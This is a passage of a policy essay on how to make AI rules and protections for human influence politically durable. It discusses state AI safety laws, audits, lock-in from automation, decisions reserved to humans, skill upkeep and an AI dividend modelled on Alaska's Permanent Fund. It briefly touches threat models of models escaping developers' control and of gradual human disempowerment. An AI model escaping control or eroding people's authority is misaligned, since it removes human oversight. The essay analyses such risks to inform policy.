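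President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back AI legislation. That may overstate the order's effect in Colorado, which had already postponed its law once before December 2025. California and New York kept their laws, and Illinois passed its own seven months after the order.

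State laws also have organised defenders. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025 and argues that only Congress could override the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A draft federal bill from June 2026, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would extend the states' approach to the whole country. Developers would report on risks and incidents to a federal centre, which would license independent organisations to audit them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also override state laws for three years, so states could not go further during that time.

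The time limit matters because states would regain their powers unless Congress acted again. Lazarus's idea of ending pre-emption if the federal programme fell short would go further, because companies that wanted one national standard would then have a reason to make the programme work.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but considers a federal standard and tougher oversight possible now. As more states pass laws, companies may become more willing to accept a federal one, since each new state could add another set of forms. That pressure favours uniform rules, which Congress could make strict or weak.

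The answers to the three diagnostic questions vary a good deal between laws.

| Law | Who gains from keeping it | What reversal would cost in December 2026 | Direction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety groups, and developers who want rivals to face the same duties | Little, because leading developers already published frameworks | Two states copied it, and California added rules for auditors |
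| New York's RAISE Act | The same groups, and a new state office | Little, because the law had not taken effect | Weaker than first proposed, but with more enforcement staff |
| Illinois's safety law | The same groups, and auditors from 2028 | Almost nothing before the first audits | Stricter than the laws it copied |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Businesses that build on these models and need information about them | Work that developers have already done to comply | In force on schedule |
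| EU rules for high-risk systems | Job applicants, borrowers and firms that sell compliance services | Money that companies have spent preparing | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |

By the first question, the state laws are not very sticky. Companies have sunk little money into complying with them, and one act of Congress could override all three. The near-unanimous vote in Illinois is better protection for now. New York is also building an institution with a stake in its law. Its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

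The laws do even worse on entrenchment. A leading developer can sincerely support SB 53 and still lose almost nothing if it disappears, just as British Columbia's taxpayers could keep their income tax cuts without the carbon tax. The laws have done best at expansion. Dougherty reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, and Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

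### Would auditors campaign for strict rules?

Auditors are the group most likely to depend on these laws for their income. Audit requirements could create an assurance industry of firms that check and certify AI. These firms would want more AI rules, just as solar firms were expected to want more climate policy.

The comparison holds only in part. Selling more solar panels usually reduces emissions, but selling more audits makes AI safer only if the audits find dangers and somebody fixes them. Auditors have a reason to support laws that cover more companies or require more frequent checks, because they would earn more. They have no obvious reason to support a ban on training certain models, which would leave them with less to audit.

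The new laws direct auditors to check paperwork. Auditors in Illinois assess whether a developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky. California similarly defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

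Broader audits have their own problems. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private firms reach highly subjective judgements without national standards to guide them. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, observes that AI ethics auditors have concentrated on bias, privacy and other issues that are easier to quantify. Auditors who can choose between checking a form and judging whether a model is safe will probably choose the form, because it is easier to check and harder to get wrong.

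In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor that keeps finding faults risks losing a client. From 2029, California will allow only registered auditors to do these audits. This could keep out incompetent firms, but registered auditors might then resist a plan to let government inspectors do the same work, much as Germany's renewables lobby reportedly resisted a carbon price that would replace its subsidies.

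The assurance industry may also stay too small to have much political influence. If ten developers each spent $5 million a year on audits, the industry would take in $50 million, compared with the more than $180 million that AI companies and investors gave political groups before the 2026 midterms. If 10,000 employers, banks and insurers each had to spend $50,000 checking the AI they use, the industry would take in $500 million. Rules on the users of AI are therefore more likely than rules on its developers to produce an assurance industry with political influence.

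Lawmakers could give auditors more reason to be strict. The state could choose auditors, pay them from the fees that developers already owe, and ask them to judge the model as well as the documents. The first useful evidence will come after Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Auditors may become allies of stricter rules if they ask for the power to test models. If they ask only for more companies to audit, the law will have more defenders but won't be much stronger.

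### Why so few laws protect human influence

Even a complete sequence ending in licences would do little about gradual disempowerment. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. People can lose their influence without any such incident. The laws cover models that escape their developers' control, but not models that take over officials' work while remaining under control.

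The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader because it includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. That could help protect the public debate people need to govern themselves. But the code still concerns what a model does, not how much of society's work people hand over to it.

Schiff attributes this gap to the fact that governments find narrow rules easier to enforce, but such rules tend to miss harms that no technical threshold captures and no single system or company causes on its own. Gradual disempowerment is one such harm.

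Rules on the use of AI in decisions about people bear more directly on human influence. They include the EU's high-risk rules and an older European data protection law that restricts decisions made solely by machines. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered decisions about jobs, loans and insurance, and let people appeal to a human where this was technically feasible. In September 2026, California added worker protections that the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes as the first of their kind in the country.

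These rules have met more setbacks than the safety laws. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule, and Colorado narrowed its law while safety laws spread to New York and Illinois. The cases are few, and late standards explain some of the European delay. But the barrier model would predict this difference, because a safety law burdens a handful of developers, some of which support it, while a rule on hiring or lending burdens employers and banks in every constituency.

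If such a rule survives its first years, it may gain firmer supporters than a safety law can. Someone who gets a loan rejection overturned by appealing to a human knows the rule helped her, but nobody can name the people SB 53 has saved from a disaster. California's worker protections may be the best early test of whether this advantage is real, because many workers already have unions that can defend those protections.

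## Policies that might preserve human influence

Efforts to make human influence last have to compete with unplanned lock-in, because handing work to AI can set off the same four processes of path dependence that Levin and colleagues want policymakers to use.

### How handing work to AI locks itself in

A procurement contract has immediate stickiness. Suppose an agency buys five years of software that assesses benefit claims, and agrees to a large fee for leaving early. A minister who dislikes the results after a year and wants to cancel has to pay the fee and find somebody else to process the claims. A service can be sticky even without a contract. If agencies closed their phone lines because citizens could use the AI-powered America.gov, a later president could not simply switch the site off.

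Data centres, like the QWERTY factory, are sticky because their owners have already spent the money. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026), a British member of parliament, puts new investment by the largest American cloud companies at over £1 trillion. Companies that have paid for buildings and chips will want to keep using them, so a slump in demand might make AI cheaper for employers instead of driving it out. Politicians as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas have called for a halt to new building, as Byrne notes, but a halt would leave the existing centres running.

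Lost skills make reversal harder every year. An agency that stops assessing claims by hand could bring its staff back after six months, but after ten years many will have retired without training successors. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that employers who replace staff with AI save money now but lose the apprenticeships that would have produced their future experts. Such replacement has probably not gone far yet, since nearly all American businesses told the Census Bureau last winter that AI had not changed their total employment. But a firm can stop training beginners without cutting its staff, and a survey of total employment would miss that.

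Personal agents are AI programs that send messages, make bookings and buy things through their owner's accounts. Their adoption could create positive feedback. Each new user gives shops and banks another reason to design their services for agents, which makes agents more useful to everyone who already has one. People who would rather do these things themselves may eventually find that websites no longer have pages for human users. This is still mostly a prediction about how businesses will respond.

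Lost skills are the most serious of these obstacles for a government that wants to take work back from AI. The government can pay to get out of a contract, but spending more will not quickly replace ten years of experience.

### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, limit how much AI systems gain, and strengthen the institutions through which people act.

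Proposed economic measures include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. Political measures would track how complicated laws have become and how much democratic procedures still affect results. These figures could help because, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns, small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. But an average can hide how influence is distributed, a limitation that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges in its own scale of human agency from 0 to 1. If ten officials directed the AI that ran a whole country, humans would be fully in control even though nearly everyone had lost their influence.

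Limits on AI could include restrictions on AI systems owning assets and laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Governments could also tax AI revenue progressively and spend the money on payments to citizens and subsidies for human work in important sectors.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to evade such rules, and to try harder the more the rules cost them. Suppose an insurer rejects a million claims a year, and human review costs $30 per rejected claim. Evading the rule saves the insurer $30 million a year. If the regulator catches one evader in ten, the fine has to exceed $300 million for compliance to be cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues call these limits "stopgaps" because companies have this incentive to evade them and because countries that hold back may fall behind.

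Their ideas for strengthening people's influence are less definite. They want faster and more representative democratic processes, AI systems whose output people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. They doubt that direct democracy would be enough, because it could expose the state to harmful ideas spreading through the culture. They say nobody has a compelling picture of a society that uses very capable AI throughout its institutions and keeps people in charge.

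"Gradual Disempowerment" fairly admits that no one has a concrete, plausible plan. "Faster democratic processes" is a goal, and an official who agreed with it would still not know what to do first. Levin and colleagues' method needs a first step that somebody has the authority to take, and at least three proposals offer one.

| | Decisions reserved to people | Paid upkeep of expertise | Public dividend from AI |
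|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stickiness | Moderate, because repeal takes an open vote | Weak, because one budget can end it | Strong for a constitutionally protected fund, weak for a yearly payment |
| Entrenchment | Professions whose members make the decisions | Staff, unions and training colleges | Everyone who receives a payment |
| Expansion | Other professions ask for the same protection | Suppliers train people to win public contracts | Other countries copy the fund |
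| Likeliest failure | People approve whatever the AI recommends | Practice becomes a formality | Voters defend AI companies' profits |

### Decisions that only people may make

The insurance rule in earlier examples lets AI decide first and a person check afterwards. A stricter law would let only people make certain decisions, such as sending someone to prison or taking a child from its parents. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper about robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, likewise asks governments to consider whether some areas should be off limits to such systems.

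Judges and social workers would defend this law because their jobs depended on it, and they are better organised than people with rejected insurance claims. They might also use their position to protect their incomes, as American doctors did when they fought public health insurance. If every profession asked for the same treatment, voters could reasonably conclude that the law existed to keep lawyers and accountants employed. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by reserving for humans only decisions that use the state's power against someone.

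The law would achieve little if people signed whatever the AI suggested. An official who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Lawmakers would therefore also have to limit caseloads, and could require officials to record their own view before seeing the AI's. Inspectors could then check how often the two views differed and which was right.

Like the insurance rule, the law would become harder to defend as AI improved. The best argument for it is that people care who has the power to imprison them, as well as how often the decisions are wrong.

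### Paying people to stay capable

A government that hands routine work to AI could pay some of its staff to keep doing that work by hand. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly manually more often during quiet parts of a flight.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) tests required practice without AI in a computer model of 100 people who lose skills as they delegate to AI. With highly capable AI and no required practice, their skill settled at 0.159, far below the model's resilience threshold of 0.5. One day in five without AI raised it to 0.305, almost double but still well short of the threshold. This suggests that a modest practice rule would limit the loss but not make an agency safe. The simulation cannot show how fast real caseworkers lose their skills, so an agency would have to test them.

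An agency can keep its staff in practice and still get most of the savings from automation. Suppose it handles a million claims a year, and each claim costs $40 by hand or $2 by AI. Full automation cuts the annual bill from $40 million to $2 million. If people keep handling one claim in five, the bill is $9.6 million, and the agency still gets 80% of the savings.

This policy would be politically hard to sustain. Passengers can see why a pilot should be able to land the plane, but few voters would notice if a benefits office could no longer run without AI. A finance minister looking for savings could cancel the staff's practice in one budget, and restoring the ability would take years. An annual test, such as running the office for a week without AI, would at least make the loss visible.

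Public purchasing could spread apprenticeships. *Short-Term Gain* proposes that governments favour suppliers that maintain them. It would also make firms disclose their training budgets and any large AI-related job cuts. The US Navy's purchases of light water reactors once gave that design a lead in the civilian market, and a government that buys a lot of software might have a similar effect on training. Suppliers that had built up apprenticeships to win contracts would then have a reason to oppose ending the preference.

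### Proposals for an AI dividend

The proposal with the most political support in 2026 was for the public to own part of the AI industry. In June, Senator Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public, through a fund, a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. According to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026), the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would pay out 5% in its first year, or about $1,000 for each person in the country. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public.

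President Trump also showed interest in public stakes, although no legal mechanism existed for them (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In Britain, Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reported that most Americans thought AI companies should hand over half their stock.

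Sanders points to the public investment funds in Norway and Alaska. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind those funds. Alaska, for example, was already entitled to royalties from its oil, while a government would have to buy AI shares or force companies to issue them. Alaska still offers a narrower lesson about how well a popular payment can survive when the law protects one part of the arrangement and leaves the rest to politicians.

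### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaskans voted in 1976 to amend the state constitution and create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals. The state can invest the fund's principal but cannot spend it without another amendment. It paid the first dividends, of $1,000 each, in 1982. Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, an opinion for the state's supreme court, sets out how an ordinary law fixed the amount:

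1. Take 21% of the fund's total net income over the last five years.
2. Move half of that into an account for dividends.
3. Divide the money among eligible residents.

If the fund earned $30 billion over five years, for example, 600,000 residents would get $5,250 each.

The formula governed payments for more than three decades. In 2016 the legislature approved the usual transfer, an estimated $1.362 billion, but Governor Bill Walker cut it to $695.65 million by veto. Legislators met the next month but did not override him, which would have required a three-quarters vote. Each resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected.

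State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the formula move money automatically, so that no governor could veto it. The court ruled against them in August 2017, holding that the amendment protected money going into the fund, but that spending the fund's income needed approval in each year's budget like other spending. By then the legislature had cut the 2017 dividend too, and the Alaska Department of Law said the ruling made both cuts constitutional. Wielechowski complained that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that required them to pay, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

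The 2026 dividend was $1,000, plus $200 for energy bills, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The dividend was also $1,000 in 1982, but prices have more than tripled since then. The fund earned $8.19 billion in its last financial year, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026), and the $1,000 dividends total roughly $600 million, or about 7% of that. Projections cited in Keithley's *The fiscal amendment* (2026) imply that the old formula, which is still law, would pay about $3.4 billion a year from 2028 to 2036.

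The protected principal did better, but its protection is incomplete. The state is supposed to top it up to keep pace with inflation, and Alaska News reports that the state has not done so for two years. At 3% inflation, a fixed sum loses about 6% of its value in that time, even if nobody spends any of it.

Politicians are disputing both parts. Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, proposed ending the dividend with a single payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). The governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitutional clause that governs the fund, and has said he would consider protecting the dividend as part of a wider deal. Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, fears that an amendment that only merged the fund's two accounts would let the state spend money it currently can't.

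The dividend should have been very secure by Levin and colleagues' test for entrenchment, because nearly every resident gets it, can see it arrive, and would lose it if the programme ended. The programme has lasted 44 years, but its many scattered supporters, even with full use of their votes, could not protect the amount from a government that wanted the money for its budget. Keithley argues that the cuts spared high earners, non-residents and oil companies from taxes. If he is right, the dividend's opponents were fewer than its supporters and had more at stake.

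### Two futures for an AI dividend

An AI dividend should aim to let most people keep some control over how companies and governments use AI. The deadline is when those institutions no longer need most people. As a first step, Congress could make the largest AI companies give a public fund new shares worth 1% of their stock every year for ten years.

Sanders's estimate implies that these companies are worth about $14 trillion. In the first year the fund would hold $140 billion of shares, and a 5% payout would give each person $20. After ten years the payment would be about $200 if share prices stayed the same. The small first payment is a serious drawback of a cautious start, because hardly anyone would campaign to protect it. Sanders's version would pay enough for people to notice, but taking half of every company at once would provoke much more opposition.

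In the good plot line, companies accept the law because it costs them less than a new tax. Congress gives the fund's shares full voting rights, lets citizens elect its board, and fixes the payout by formula. The payment is only $60 by the third year, but board elections have become a contest over how companies use AI. In the fifth year, the board joins with pension funds to make companies publish how many decisions their customers have handed over. When Congress is tempted to take the money during a recession, unions and consumer groups defend the fund because they would lose its votes as well as the cash. Other countries set up similar funds.

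The bad plot line begins with the same transfer of shares, but the Treasury holds them and Congress approves the dividend every year. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, and in this version it protects them. In the fifth year, Congress considers a law that would reserve more decisions for people. Companies warn that it would reduce their profits, and everybody's dividend, by a tenth. The bill fails because voters can see the money they would lose but not the influence they would keep. Later, when many people have lost their jobs to AI and rely on the dividend, Congress halves it in a budget crisis and raises it again before an election.

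| When | Sign to watch | Good plot line | Bad plot line |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law passes | Who votes the fund's shares | A board that citizens elect | The Treasury, or nobody |
| When the law passes | What sets the payment | A formula that binds Congress | The yearly budget |
| By year 3 | Who objects when someone proposes a cut | Organised groups with money and members | Scattered individuals |
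| By year 5 | How politicians use the dividend in debates about AI rules | As a reason for public control | As a reason to avoid rules that reduce profits |
| By year 10 | How much recipients depend on it | Most have other income | Many could not pay their rent without it |

The terms of the law are the most useful signs of whether an AI dividend will last, because they are known before any payments go out, while campaigners can still change them. Alaska followed its dividend formula for over thirty years before a governor cut the payment, so Congress might also leave an AI dividend alone for a long time. But one state is weak evidence about timing, and a federal government that already runs large deficits would have a reason to take the money sooner.

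Even in the good plot line, people get their influence from the votes attached to the shares, and a payment alone would give them none. A $1,000 dividend would replace only 2% of a $50,000 salary, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that even a much larger one could leave people comfortable but without influence. They cite the writer Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution very rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

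Sanders's commission is meant to supply the missing power, but the commissioners would hold it, and citizens could influence them only as far as they could influence whoever appointed them. A dividend is a reasonable way to protect people's welfare from automation, but it is not a substitute for their influence.

### Supporters who are losing their influence

Levin and colleagues' strategy depends on supporters who can make politicians regret ignoring them. California's renewable energy companies had money to spend on a campaign, unions can strike, and pensioners vote. Gradual disempowerment erodes these sources of power. A policy to protect human influence could therefore become easier to repeal even if it won more supporters every year.

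A policy's supporters can grow in number and still lose combined influence if each person's influence falls fast enough. If the number of supporters grows by 10% a year while the average supporter's influence falls by 15%, then after ten years the policy has 2.6 times as many supporters, but their combined influence has fallen by about half. If each person's influence fell by only 5% a year, their combined influence would rise by more than half. Nobody can measure influence this precisely, but the point does not depend on the exact numbers. Climate policy has no equivalent problem, because global warming does not take away a solar company's ability to lobby.

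A dividend gives people a reason to defend it but no new means of doing so, unless it comes with votes. A law that reserves decisions for people keeps some people necessary, so judges or soldiers could still refuse to cooperate with a government that tried to abolish their role. Paid practice makes it possible to switch the AI off, which gives ministers some bargaining power over its supplier, but it does not make the government depend on its staff. Policies that keep people necessary are therefore better protected than policies that compensate them for no longer being needed. However, they give power to particular professions, and a judge's ability to refuse an order does little for an unemployed driver unless she can count on the judge to use it for her.

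### Whether anything could replace that influence

Acting early would help, because people have more influence now than they may have later. In the example above, suppose each person's influence stays constant for five years before it starts to fall by 15% a year. The supporters' combined influence grows by 61% over those five years, then takes about seven more to fall back to its starting level. The policy is therefore protected for about twelve years, but not permanently.

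People have the most influence early on, when they have the least reason to worry about losing it. Callander's proposal for an early, independent AI agency faces this problem as well as the regulator's lack of knowledge. Policies with some immediate benefit are the easiest to start early. For example, a welfare office's ability to work without AI is also useful when its AI supplier has an outage or doubles the price.

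Constitutional protection could preserve a policy after its supporters had weakened. Alaska's experience suggests that it works best when a judge can check compliance. A judge can tell whether a legislature has spent a fund's principal, but would struggle to tell whether it had respected "human influence". A clause would therefore have to name something observable, such as a minimum number of trained staff or a ban on automated imprisonment. A vague clause might protect much less than its drafters hoped, since the Alaskan court read its constitution closely and refused to extend the protection from the fund to the payment.

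Even a precise clause works only if officials obey the courts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. Judges might keep issuing orders that the government could ignore without needing anyone's cooperation. *The Digital Gorilla*, by Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), proposes a wider set of checks and balances that treats advanced AI as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They acknowledge that their proposals assume liberal democratic institutions able to distribute power, which gradual disempowerment could hollow out.

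AI tools that work for citizens might slow the loss of human influence itself. Kulveit and colleagues' AI delegates could read a thousand-page draft regulation overnight, tell a tenant which clause affects her, and find ten thousand others with the same complaint. Scattered groups often lose to organised ones because organising takes time and money, and these tools would reduce both. Alaska's dividend recipients, for instance, might have defended their payments more effectively with such help.

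But companies and ministries would also have AI delegates, probably better ones. Officials who received a million well-written objections might have another AI summarise them. A delegate supplied by a large AI company might also not push hard for a law that would reduce the company's profits. A government could pay for independent delegates and require every supplier to let users take their data elsewhere, which would also weaken the lock-in that personal agents create. Universal basic compute would guarantee everyone access to AI, though *Embodied AI* describes such proposals as "very sparse and abstract".

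Better arguments also help only if someone has to respond to them. A claimant whose AI writes an excellent appeal wins because a court can order the agency to pay. These tools would add most to people's influence while governments still have to obey courts and election results. During that time, citizens could use the tools to campaign for reserving some decisions for humans and keeping staff trained to make them, so that people remain necessary.
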